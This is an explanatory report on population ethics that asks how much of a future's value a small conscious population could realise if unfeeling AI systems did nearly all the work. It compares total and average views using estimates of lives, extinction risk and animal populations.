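# How small a conscious population could carry the value of an AI-run future

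## The two futures being compared

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It covers questions such as whether parents make the world better by having a happy child. It also applies to a possible future run by AI. Suppose that AI systems come to do nearly all the work of a civilisation that lasts for a very long time, and that these systems feel nothing. The only beings whose lives can go well or badly are a small group of conscious biological humans or brain emulations, which are computer simulations detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. How much of the future's potential value would this group realise, and how small could the group be before most of that value disappeared?

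### From an uninhabited society to a conscious core

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the limiting case, in which the group has shrunk to nothing. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) starts from a time when people can copy their minds onto computers. Once engineers can also split minds into modules and connect the modules of different minds, an uploaded person can buy arithmetic from a specialist instead of doing it themselves, then language, and eventually decisions about how to live. Those who keep these abilities may enjoy using them, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they lose ground to competitors who outsource. After enough outsourcing, human-like minds may have no place in the economy.

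What remains could be cleverer and more intricate than anything alive today. Bostrom compares it to corporations and states, which are also complicated but are usually assumed to feel nothing beyond what their members feel. He calls a rich world containing only such things "an uninhabited society". In his view, the catastrophe is that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, and a world of conscious machines need not be any worse than a world of humans. He presents the scenario as something competition could produce, not as a prediction.

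Later in the same essay, Bostrom describes a less complete version of the disaster. Conscious agents might lose everything and die out, or they might survive, possibly in the same numbers as before, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. Bostrom doubts that they could defend their property for long. Even if they could, he counts the outcome as a disaster, because their unconscious competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that conscious beings would have put to better use. But he allows that unconscious agents could do good on balance if they increased the total stock of resources, as robots that own property but feel nothing might. The conscious group would then hold a smaller share of a much larger total.

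In this report, the "conscious core", or "core", is the surviving group. Bostrom's verdict on it depends on the premise that far more conscious life would have been far better. He does not argue for this premise at that point, and theories of population differ on whether it is true.

### Why anyone would want a core

One motive is doubt about whether machines can feel. If they cannot, filling a galaxy with apparently happy AI systems benefits nobody, and the conscious beings already here are the ones to look after. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, three prominent theorists of consciousness, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. In *Unconscious by default*, Fleming (2026) objects that they define intelligence too broadly, as the performing of functions. Every capacity an experimenter could measure in a machine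 then counts as intelligence, and none can count as a sign of consciousness, so their conclusion follows from a definition instead of from evidence. He adds that if some overlooked biological process turns out to matter, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon. The objection shows only that AI consciousness is an open question.

Attempts to weigh the evidence for consciousness in current AI systems have come out against it, with reservations. A 2026 review of the field, *The state of AI consciousness research*, describes how Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew fourteen indicator properties from the leading theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against them. In 2023 and again in 2026 they concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate, but that engineers could probably build one with many of the properties using current techniques. In *Initial results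 of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) considered a wider range of views. They took 13 stances on what consciousness requires and linked them to 206 observable properties, such as being carbon-based or keeping an internal model of oneself. They then asked experts how likely a given system was to have each property, and averaged the results according to how plausible experts found each stance. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and far less heavily than against ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. It strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. AI has changed a good deal since 2024, so these results are a weak guide to the systems of late 2026.

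Experts surveyed on the question think machines will probably have subjective experience eventually. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists, who gave a median probability of 90% that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, 73% that one ever will, and 50% that one will by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously, but a broader sample gave similar long-run answers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Their median probability that AI had subjective experience was 1% at the time, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and their median probability that it never would was 10%. The two surveys therefore imply a probability of roughly 10% to 27% that no machine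 will ever have subjective experience, though the exact figures deserve little weight.

The other motive applies even if machines can feel. A being that can enjoy its existence can also suffer, and copies of it could suffer in enormous numbers, so a cautious civilisation might prefer tools that feel nothing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that we should try to avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. They consider unconscious imitations an acceptable substitute where entertainment calls for characters who suffer. The conscious core extends this substitution to a whole economy. The idea already has some support. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of the American public, but only 17% of AI researchers, agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience.

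Such a policy might be hard to carry out. Caviola and Saad asked their specialists what share of the conscious computer systems existing ten years after the first one would have been created on purpose, and the median estimate was 37%. Some participants expected consciousness to arise as a by-product of pursuing other goals. A civilisation that wanted unconscious machines would therefore have to know which designs to avoid.

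The comparison depends on why the machines feel nothing. If silicon cannot support consciousness, brain emulations on silicon chips feel nothing either, so the core has to be biological and every rival future full of happy digital people is ruled out. If the machines are unconscious because of their design, both the core and its rivals can include conscious emulations. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey rated brain simulations as the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle.

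### The assumption that welfare needs consciousness

Welfare is whatever makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. The case of the conscious core assumes that only conscious beings have welfare. Most specialists accept this. When Caviola and Saad asked them whether a computer with no capacity for experience could still have welfare, they gave a median probability of 10%. But Caviola and Saad also note that participants who favoured the assumption said very little about the published alternatives. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for instance, have argued that desires, or having goods such as knowledge, could give an AI system welfare. Other possible grounds for welfare include the capacity to reflect on one's goals and reasons, and "access consciousness", in which information is available for reasoning and report whether or not anything is felt.

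If one of these alternatives is right, the AI systems surrounding the core have welfare of their own, which could far exceed the core's, and it matters much less how small the core can be. Fleming, by contrast, thinks that moral status may rest on features of biology itself, such as frailty and the constant need to keep a body going, so a machine could have the functions we associate with consciousness and still have no moral claims. On that view a biological core would again be the only group that counts morally, but because of its biology rather than its consciousness.

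### Putting a number on a future

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many. It needs a measure of how each person fares, usually lifetime welfare, which is how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it, with the bad stretches set against the good. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for that being. Suppose one outcome contains ten lives at a level of 80 and another contains a thousand different lives at 60. The second has more welfare in total and the first has more per head, so we need an axiology to decide which outcome is better.

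To say that a core "carries the value" of a future, we also need a scale for whole futures. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has value *v* when getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *v* and extinction with probability 1 − *v*. This value is the future's share of achievable value. A future worth 0.3, for example, is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

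Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores above 0.9. So anyone who thinks a core would be mostly great must prefer a guaranteed core to a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity. The question of size is then how few lives it takes to reach 0.5 or 0.9. These thresholds are only markers, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55.

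Zero on this scale is the value of extinction, which is different from zero lifetime welfare for a single life. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor, so Bostrom's uninhabited society scores 0 however impressive its machines are. A future whose core of people had wretched lives could score below 0.

Which future is assigned a value of 1 also depends on the axiology. If only the average quality of life matters, the best feasible future might have a small population. Some axiologies yield no number, because the method requires a view that can consistently rank any two gambles. If a view treats two futures as incomparable, there is no probability at which the gamble and the guarantee are equally good.

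A future with a low score can still be very good by ordinary standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, and argue that on many views it would achieve only a very small fraction of the value that was possible. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher than that.

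### The reference core and the settled future

The arithmetic compares two invented futures. In the reference core, 10 million people are alive at any time and each lives for 100 years. The core lasts a billion years, or 10 million consecutive lifetimes. In the settled future, humanity spreads across the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and also lasts a billion years. Its population comes from *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom (2003) assumes 10¹³ stars with room for about 10¹⁰ biological humans around each.

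| | Reference core | Settled future |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at any time | 10⁷ | 10²³ |
| Length of each life | 100 years | 100 years |
| Duration | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |
| Lives in all | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |

If the settled future's people live on computers instead, the number of lives rises to about 10⁴⁵. Even the biological version has 10¹⁶ lives for every one in the core. We first assume that all these lives go equally well, so the two futures differ only in how many people live. Whether 10¹⁶ times as many lives have 10¹⁶ times the value depends on the axiology.

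### Three senses of "small"

The reference core has about one eight-hundredth of the Earth's present population. It is small in its number of minds, the resources it needs, and the amount of experience it contains, but a population could be small in one of these ways and not in the others.

A conscious population can use a small share of resources and still be very large. The computing figures in *Astronomical Waste* imply that a single star could run about 10²⁵ emulated humans at once, a hundred times the population of a future settled by biological humans. The emulated humans would occupy one star in ten trillion and leave the rest to the machines. Conversely, a few thousand people could have unconscious robots working the matter and energy of a galaxy for their benefit.

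Experience can also grow while the headcount stays fixed. Bostrom and Shulman list several ways one mind may have more of it than another: a wider scope of awareness, stronger pleasures and pains, or more subjective time. They take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so a thousand emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience as many years in each calendar year as a million ordinary people. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but observed that population size can reach such extremes without any conceptual difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reply that population size is only one of several ways digital minds could get far more benefit than humans from the same resources. If they are right, increasing a core's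 welfare does not necessarily require more people.

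## The total view and astronomical waste

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. A happy life adds to the sum and a miserable one subtracts from it. It makes no difference who has the welfare, or where or when they live. If all lives go equally well, value is proportional to the number of lives, so the settled future, with 10¹⁶ times as many lives as the reference core, is 10¹⁶ times as good.

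### The case for adding lives up

Most people think a good life is worth having. If it harms nobody else, it seems to improve the world, and it is hard to see why it should count for less because strangers in distant galaxies are also living well. The total view follows if each life counts independently of the others, in proportion to its welfare.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a stricter argument, which he adapts from Derek Parfit. It compares three worlds:

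| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | the same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains a little and the added people have lives just worth living. Z seems better than A+, since the same people exist in both and Z has higher total and average welfare, distributed more equally. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A, even though every life in Z is far worse than the lives in A. Huemer can construct a world like A+ whenever the larger population has even slightly more total welfare than the smaller one, so he takes the argument to support the total view in general.

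Let A be the core, a small group of very happy people. Let A+ be the same group, slightly happier, plus settlers around other stars whose lives are modest but worth living. Let Z be a large, equal population with more total welfare. Anyone who thinks A is better than Z has to reject a step in the argument. Rejecting the step from A+ to Z means holding that equality makes an outcome worse, which almost nobody believes. Someone who rejects transitivity could prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and would then pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with, minus the money. The step from A to A+ is the one most often rejected, and the average view and critical-level views both reject it in some cases. Huemer replies that everyone who exists in both worlds is better off in A+, so even a person who gives no weight to the settlers should prefer it.

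Some people object to the whole exercise. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, holds that utilitarianism is a theory of how a community should distribute its resources, and that utility is a device for comparing distributions, not a quantity in people's heads that anyone could add up. The second point matters little here, because the comparison between the core and the settled future assumes that all the lives are equally good and so only requires counting them. The first is more serious, because if the theory applies only within a community, it cannot tell us how large the community should be. Huemer discusses philosophers with a related doubt, who deny that one world can be better than another except for someone or for some purpose. He reports that he understands the question of which world is better and that it does not seem to him to be a misuse of words, but he does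 not try to refute them. Every axiology in this report assumes, as he does, that the question makes sense.

### Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* opens by observing that suns are heating empty rooms. Bostrom wanted to know how many lives the wasted energy could have supported. He mentions an earlier estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives for every century in which nobody colonises our supercluster, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all of this energy, and no known technology comes close.

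His own method is to count stars:

1. The Virgo Supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so all the stars together could support 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings in convincing detail adds little.
4. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ human minds running at once, or about 10³⁸ lives per century if each lasts a hundred years.

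For readers who doubt that a computer could support a person, Bostrom gives a lower estimate that counts only biological people in the settled future. Even on this estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay. He assumes that these lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably give its members decent conditions.

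At equal welfare, then, the reference core realises 10⁻¹⁶ of the settled future's value, or 10⁻³¹ if the settlers live on computers. The biological settlers together live as many years in about three seconds as the core's population does in its billion years. The inputs are rough, but large errors in them would not change the conclusion. If Bostrom's biological figure were a million times too high, the core's share would still be only 10⁻¹⁰.

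The Virgo Supercluster is also a small part of what a civilisation could reach. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies beyond a certain distance are out of reach even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within this distance the affectable universe, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts its radius at about 16.6 billion light years. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies inside it. They conclude that if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use. With their figure of 10²² reachable stars and Bostrom's assumptions about each star, the core's share falls further.

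| Rival future, lasting a billion years | Lives | Reference core's share |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo Supercluster, biological humans | 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Virgo Supercluster, lives on computers | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻³¹ |
| All reachable stars, biological humans | 10³⁹ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| All reachable stars, lives on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |

By this standard the settled future is a failure, since it uses only a billionth of the reachable stars. Bostrom chose the smaller region partly because a larger one is more likely to be partly occupied by other civilisations. Whichever region is right, on the total view a future with only a small population of ordinary people can't be "mostly great". To score 0.5, a future needs half as many people as the best feasible one, if their lives are equally good and equally long. If the best feasible future were the biological settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, 5 × 10²² people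 would have to be alive at any time.

The conclusion does not require hedonism or all of utilitarianism. Bostrom notes that it also holds if welfare includes friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty, so long as a good life does not count for less because other people have good lives too or because it comes later. He thinks both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, if variety is part of what matters but stops increasing as the population grows, the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part of value keeps adding up.

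A share this small has uncomfortable implications for gambles. If the settled future is the best feasible one, then on the total view a one in 10¹⁵ chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as a guaranteed core. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a milder example, in which views of this kind favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future over the certainty of their common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people. They grant that this can seem fanatical, and it is one motive for placing an upper bound on value. A defender of the total view can reply that it only ranks outcomes, and that it may be wrong to stake everyone's life on a long shot even if the long shot has the higher expected value. This reply makes the view easier to accept, but it doesn't change the core's score.

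### Staying small for a while, or for ever

In one forum argument about futures full of unconscious digital minds, "tragic curtailment" means that humans survive only as a very small population. They might live in luxury or serve the machines, but either way the future is far smaller than it could have been, and on many views far worse. In the same argument, the outcome is a success if the unconscious minds do the tedious work and all of humanity lives well. A small population living in luxury would also fit that description, so the objection is to its size, and it has most force if the population can never grow.

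Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By this definition, a core that could never grow would be an existential catastrophe, however happy its members were.

A core that stays small only temporarily is a very different case. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. To simplify, suppose a settled universe would last a billion years. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point adds 10 million years in expectation, which makes up for a delay of that length. He concludes that someone who holds the total view should care about safety far more than speed, though he allows that speed matters more to those whose concern is people already alive.

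Suppose a civilisation spends 10,000 years as a small core before it expands. It loses one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, the same as an extra 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. Cosmic expansion also puts about one star in 5 billion out of reach each year, or about two in a million over the whole delay. The total loss is about 10²⁵ biological lives, a hundred billion times as many as the reference core would have in its whole history, but it is a tiny fraction of what remains. If a pause gave people time to find out which machines can feel, and so lowered the chance of filling the universe with unfeeling ones by even a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain would be about ten times the loss.

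The greater danger is that the core dies out during the pause. If its yearly extinction risk is one in a million, it has about a 1% chance of dying out within 10,000 years, and the expected loss from that is a thousand times the loss from the delay. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether a small population in one place is safer than one that has begun to spread.

It also depends on whether the core would ever choose to grow. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay, likens people who want a small future to residents who block new housing near their homes (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard"). In both cases, the people already there hold the power and those who would benefit from growth have no say; in the cosmic case, they don't exist yet. The result could be a utopia that wastes most of the value available on the total view. But the essay stresses that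 a later generation could change its mind, and that if even a few people keep having larger families, their descendants will eventually make up most of the population. Growing at 1% a year, 10 million people would become 10²³ in about 3,700 years if there were room for them, so travel would limit their growth long before birth rates did.

Members of the core would also have little to lose by letting others in. One commenter on the essay points out that the Milky Way has enough stars to give everyone now alive a solar system. In a core of 10 million people, each person could have thousands. The commenter thinks people who kept the rest of the universe empty would more likely do so for aesthetic reasons, such as a liking for untouched space, than to protect their own comfort.

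A small conscious core could be kept small permanently, even if it later wanted to grow, if others already own the resources it would need. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, because a star system may be easier to defend than to take. The core can later expand into stars that unconscious machines settled on its behalf, but probably not into stars the machines hold for their own purposes.

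### How long the core lasts

The number of lives in a future depends on how many people are alive at once and how long the population lasts. If a population faces the same extinction risk *p* every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Adding these chances up over all future years gives an expected lifetime of 1/*p* years. The expected total for a core of *N* people is therefore *N*/*p* years of human life, so halving the risk does as much good as doubling the population.

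With a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, a core of 10 million people would last 10,000 years on average and contain a billion lives of 100 years each. A core of only 10,000 people with a yearly risk of one in a billion would contain a hundred billion. The reference core would need that same one-in-a-billion risk to last the full billion years on average. Ord has elsewhere put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If a core of 10 million faced extinction at that rate in every century, it would last 600 years on average and contain about 60 million lives. The assumption of constant risk may be too pessimistic, since a civilisation that survives its early dangers might become much safer, but the reference core's total of 10¹⁴ lives still depends on an extremely low risk of extinction.

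A population of biological humans also has a lower limit on its size. Conservation biologists call this the minimum viable population, the smallest that has a good chance of lasting. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a well-known rule that a population needs the equivalent of 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long term. The actual headcount has to be several times higher, because not everyone has children and some have many more than others. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed published estimates for 212 species and found a median minimum of about 4,000 individuals, with wide variation between species.

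A few thousand people might therefore be enough, but only by a modest standard of survival. Mark Shaffer, who introduced one of the standard definitions in 1981, asked for a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk is constant, that means about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year and an expected lifetime of about 100,000 years, one ten-thousandth of the reference core's. Stored embryos or gene editing could lower the minimum population. Brain emulations wouldn't need genetic diversity, although near-identical copies might share a fatal weakness. In a civilisation run by AI, the core's survival probably depends less on its size than on whether the machines keep protecting it. If so, a smaller core need not be much more fragile, and its main fault on the total view is that it contains fewer lives.

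### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it leads to what Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, calls the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagines ten billion people with excellent lives. On the total view, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictures these lives as painless but drab, containing only "muzak and potatoes". Their small amounts of good add up, just as the most milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop. He thinks most people will find this conclusion hard to accept.

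In the worked example, the settled future is so much larger than the core that the two are equally good if each settler has only 10⁻¹⁶ as much welfare as a member of the core. A settler would then get as much welfare in a whole lifetime as someone in the core gets in about a third of a microsecond.

But rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion does not show that the core has most of the value. The settlers in the main comparison live exactly as well as the core's members, and there are far more of them. To believe that it does, we would have to think that 10³⁰ excellent lives are hardly better than 10¹⁴. That is a much stronger claim than saying that no number of drab lives could outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones.

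Defenders of the total view have several answers to Parfit, one of which is that our reactions to such cases are unreliable. Huemer notes that when we compare the two populations, we tend to imagine living in one of them, and we would rather live in the smaller, happier one. He adds that we have little feeling for large numbers. Both biases would also make a core look better than it is, since it is easier to picture joining a happy community of 10 million than to grasp the difference between 10¹⁴ lives and 10³⁰.

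Another answer is that a real civilisation would never have reason to create such drab lives. Parfit points out that it takes many resources to bring a life up to the level where it is worth living. A civilisation trying to get the most welfare from its resources would not keep spending them on people who gained almost nothing beyond that level. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* adds that digital people could choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy, so a large population need not be poor. But Parfit argues that if a principle ranks a terrible outcome as the best, it is no defence that we cannot bring that outcome about. He is right that the ranking would still be mistaken. When we choose between actual futures, though, it matters a good deal that the larger one need not be drab.

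The alternatives to the total view have problems too. Budolfson and Spears (2022) write in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal arguments have proved that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires giving up some other principle. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists many attempts to avoid it, including giving each extra person less value than the last, discounting the welfare of future people and abandoning transitivity. These attempts often succeed, but they have other counterintuitive results.

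*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Its 29 signatories, most of them philosophers and economists, do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about the reasons for their shared position. They report that Parfit, late in life, called it a mistake to reject a strong argument merely because its conclusion is implausible. The paper mostly collects existing arguments, and its signatories are not a representative sample of the field, but it is still good evidence that many specialists no longer treat the Repugnant Conclusion as a refutation of theories that imply it.

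Some signatories question whether "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context, which is awkward for the total view itself because its sum depends on where zero lies. If 10³⁰ lives are just above zero, raising zero slightly turns the best outcome into the worst. The reference core would still have a positive value, since we can suppose its members are very well off.

### Much welfare, or many minds

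The total view doesn't require welfare to be spread over many lives. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. On the total view, it would be best to give the monster everything. A core of such beings could match the settled future if each of its 10¹⁴ lives contained 10¹⁶ times the welfare of an ordinary one. Moorhouse and MacAskill note, however, that if each extra year adds less to a life than the year before, a few very long-lived beings would miss most of the value that a larger population could have had. But if enhanced minds escape such limits and turn resources into welfare more efficiently than ordinary people do, the best future on the total view could have a very small population.

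## The average view and the question of who else is counted

On the average view, or average utilitarianism, an outcome is better the higher the average lifetime welfare of the people in it. The number of people matters only through its effect on that average. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas (2024), *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, ten billion people exist, each with a welfare of 1, and someone could either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are enough of them, but on the average view it is always worse, because the average ends up below 1.5 instead of at 2.

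On the average view, a small conscious core looks close to ideal. If unconscious machines do all the work and only 10 million people share the proceeds, those people could presumably live extremely well, and adding a galaxy full of slightly less happy people would only lower the average. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher (2000) gives an extreme case, in which a world containing one person with a welfare of 100 has a higher average than a world of ten billion people at 99.99999. He regards this as a reason to reject averaging.

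Few philosophers accept the average view, though its defenders have included the economist John Harsanyi. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since any number of drab lives has a lower average than ten billion excellent ones. Tarsney (2021) notes in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that it is also what selfish people would choose from behind one natural veil of ignorance, where each has an equal chance of being anyone in the outcome. But this argument assumes that the chooser will exist either way, so it leaves out whatever the extra people in a larger population would lose by never existing. Pressman (2015) starts *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* by observing that every theory of population seems to have unpalatable implications, so a few awkward results aren't enough to reject the average view.

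Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, appeals to an intuition he says many people share, that the number of future people is unimportant so long as there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. A core that lasted a billion years would nearly fit that description.

### Which lives go into the average

The simplest version of the view averages over the people alive at a given time. Parfit points out that this version implies it would have been better if everyone except the best-off had just died. Suppose a core has two members, whose lifetime welfare would be 100 and 60. If the second dies halfway through life, the average among the living rises from 80 to 100. Parfit's own version averages over whole lives, including those that have ended. The second member's lifetime welfare is now only about 30, so the average falls to 65, as it should.

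A defender might accept this and still leave out people who died long ago, by averaging only over lives that our choices can affect. If the average covered future lives alone, the core's size would not matter, and one happy person would do as well as 10³⁰ equally happy settlers. We also could not compare either future with extinction, which would leave no lives to average.

Tarsney and Thomas object that the reason to do something is that it makes the world better, and it is hard to see why only improvements to the part that comes afterwards should count. They also show that people who share this restricted view can work against each other. Suppose Ann must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who lives now, or one with a welfare of −1, who lives later. Ben must then create either three people with a welfare of 5 each or one with a welfare of 6.

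If Ann creates the earlier person, Ben ignores that life as past and creates the one person at 6. The average is then 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the miserable later person, Ben has to include that life in his average, and he gets a higher average by adding the three people at 5. The average is then 3.5, so Ann creates the miserable person to influence Ben's choice. Both would have preferred the neutral earlier life followed by the three good ones. Such conflicts could arise many times in a core spanning millions of generations, and averaging over everyone who ever lives avoids them.

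### Measuring the core against the human past

Let *B* be the number of lives in the background population, meaning all those that exist whatever we choose, and let *b* be their average welfare. If *N* new people live at a level *w*, the average becomes

*b* + (*w* − *b*) × *N*/(*N* + *B*).

The new lives therefore move the average a fraction *N*/(*N* + *B*) of the way from *b*, where extinction would leave it, to their own average. If the best feasible future is very large and its people live no better than those in the core, this fraction is close to the core's share of achievable value.

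The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion humans have lived so far. If only humans count, a future needs nine times as many lives, or about 10¹², to move the average 90% of the way from past welfare to its own. The reference core has 10¹⁴ lives and moves it 99.9% of the way. The settled future moves it almost exactly all the way, which is only a tenth of a percentage point further. If past lives averaged zero, the core would be the better future if its people had 0.12% more welfare than the settlers.

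Over the same billion years, a much smaller core of about 105,000 people alive at any time would be enough for a score of 0.9, and about 12,000 would be enough for 0.5. Even the 4,000 or so that conservation biologists give as a typical minimum viable population would score about 0.25.

However, even when the average view is most favorable to small populations, it requires them to last long enough to include a great many lives. If the reference core of 10 million people lasts only 1,000 years, it will include 10⁸ lives and move the average less than 0.1% of the way. It would need to last about 1.2 million years to move the average halfway and 10.5 million years to move it 90% of the way. At the extinction rate that Ord's one-in-six estimate implies, the core would include about 60 million lives and hardly change the average.

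### Counting animals

Most creatures that have ever felt anything were not human. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, assuming that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. The same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over 500 million years, assuming 10¹³ were alive at any time. They intend both figures as cautious minimums. In his earlier paper, Tarsney assumed faster turnover because most wild animals die young, and got 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals and 5 × 10²² vertebrates.

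Counting insects would raise the total much further. By an often-quoted estimate, 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any moment. If that number had held for 400 million years, with one generation a year, 4 × 10²⁷ insects would have lived. The last row of the table uses a round 10²⁷ as an illustration.

| Background population | Lives | How far the core moves the average | How far the settled future moves it |
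|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1.17 × 10¹¹ | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| Mammals, weighted by brain cells and lifespan | 10¹³ | 0.9 | almost 1 |
| Mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a human | 10¹⁶ | 0.01 | almost 1 |
| Mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00015 | almost 1 |
| Vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | almost 1 |
| Illustrative total with insects | 10²⁷ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.999 |

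If the average includes insects, the core achieves a ten-trillionth of what the settled future does. It is then a waste on the average view, much as it is on the total view. But the two views still differ over how large a future needs to be. With 10²⁷ background lives, a score of 0.9 on the average view requires 9 × 10²⁷ new ones, which is less than 1% of the settled future's population, while the same score on the total view requires 90% of that population.

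Tarsney and Thomas discuss the objection behind the table's second and third rows, that a mouse should perhaps count for less in the average because it is so much simpler than a human. They reply that unequal weights conflict with the ideal of treating everyone's interests impartially, and that the weights people propose still leave the background far larger than the present human population. This reply works for comparing the past with the present generation, but less well against a core of 10¹⁴ lives. Weighting mammals by the number of cells in the cortex and by lifespan brings the core's score from 0.00015 back up to 0.9. A defender of the core who holds the average view therefore has to defend a particular way of weighting animals, one that gives little weight to fish and insects.

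Leaving out the past would not guarantee a small background either. Tarsney and Thomas note that most of our choices have little effect on how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century. By their cautious figures, those animals include another 10¹² mammals, more than eight times the number of humans who have ever lived. The core's world might have no wild animals, but if they survive in both futures, they belong in the background of both.

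There may also be life elsewhere. The whole universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas call this possibility entirely speculative and put much less confidence in it than in their count of animals. If it is true, though, even the settled future would be only a small part of the population being averaged.

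The quality of the background lives is harder to estimate than their number. If most of them were small animals that died soon after birth, Tarsney and Thomas expect the average to be near zero and perhaps slightly negative. If most belong to advanced alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything. If those aliens live better than the core's people do, the core lowers the average and the settled future lowers it further, so extinction is better than either. The core's small size would then be an advantage only because it would lower the average less.

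### Why the average starts to behave like a sum

The animals in the table bring the average view closer to the total view, and Tarsney and Thomas prove that a similar result holds quite generally. If the background has average welfare *c*, we can calculate how much a group of new people changes the average by subtracting *c* from each new person's welfare, adding up the results, and dividing that sum by the number of people who ever live. When the background is vastly larger than any group we could add, the number of people who ever live is practically the same whatever we do, so ranking outcomes by their average gives the same order as ranking them by that sum.

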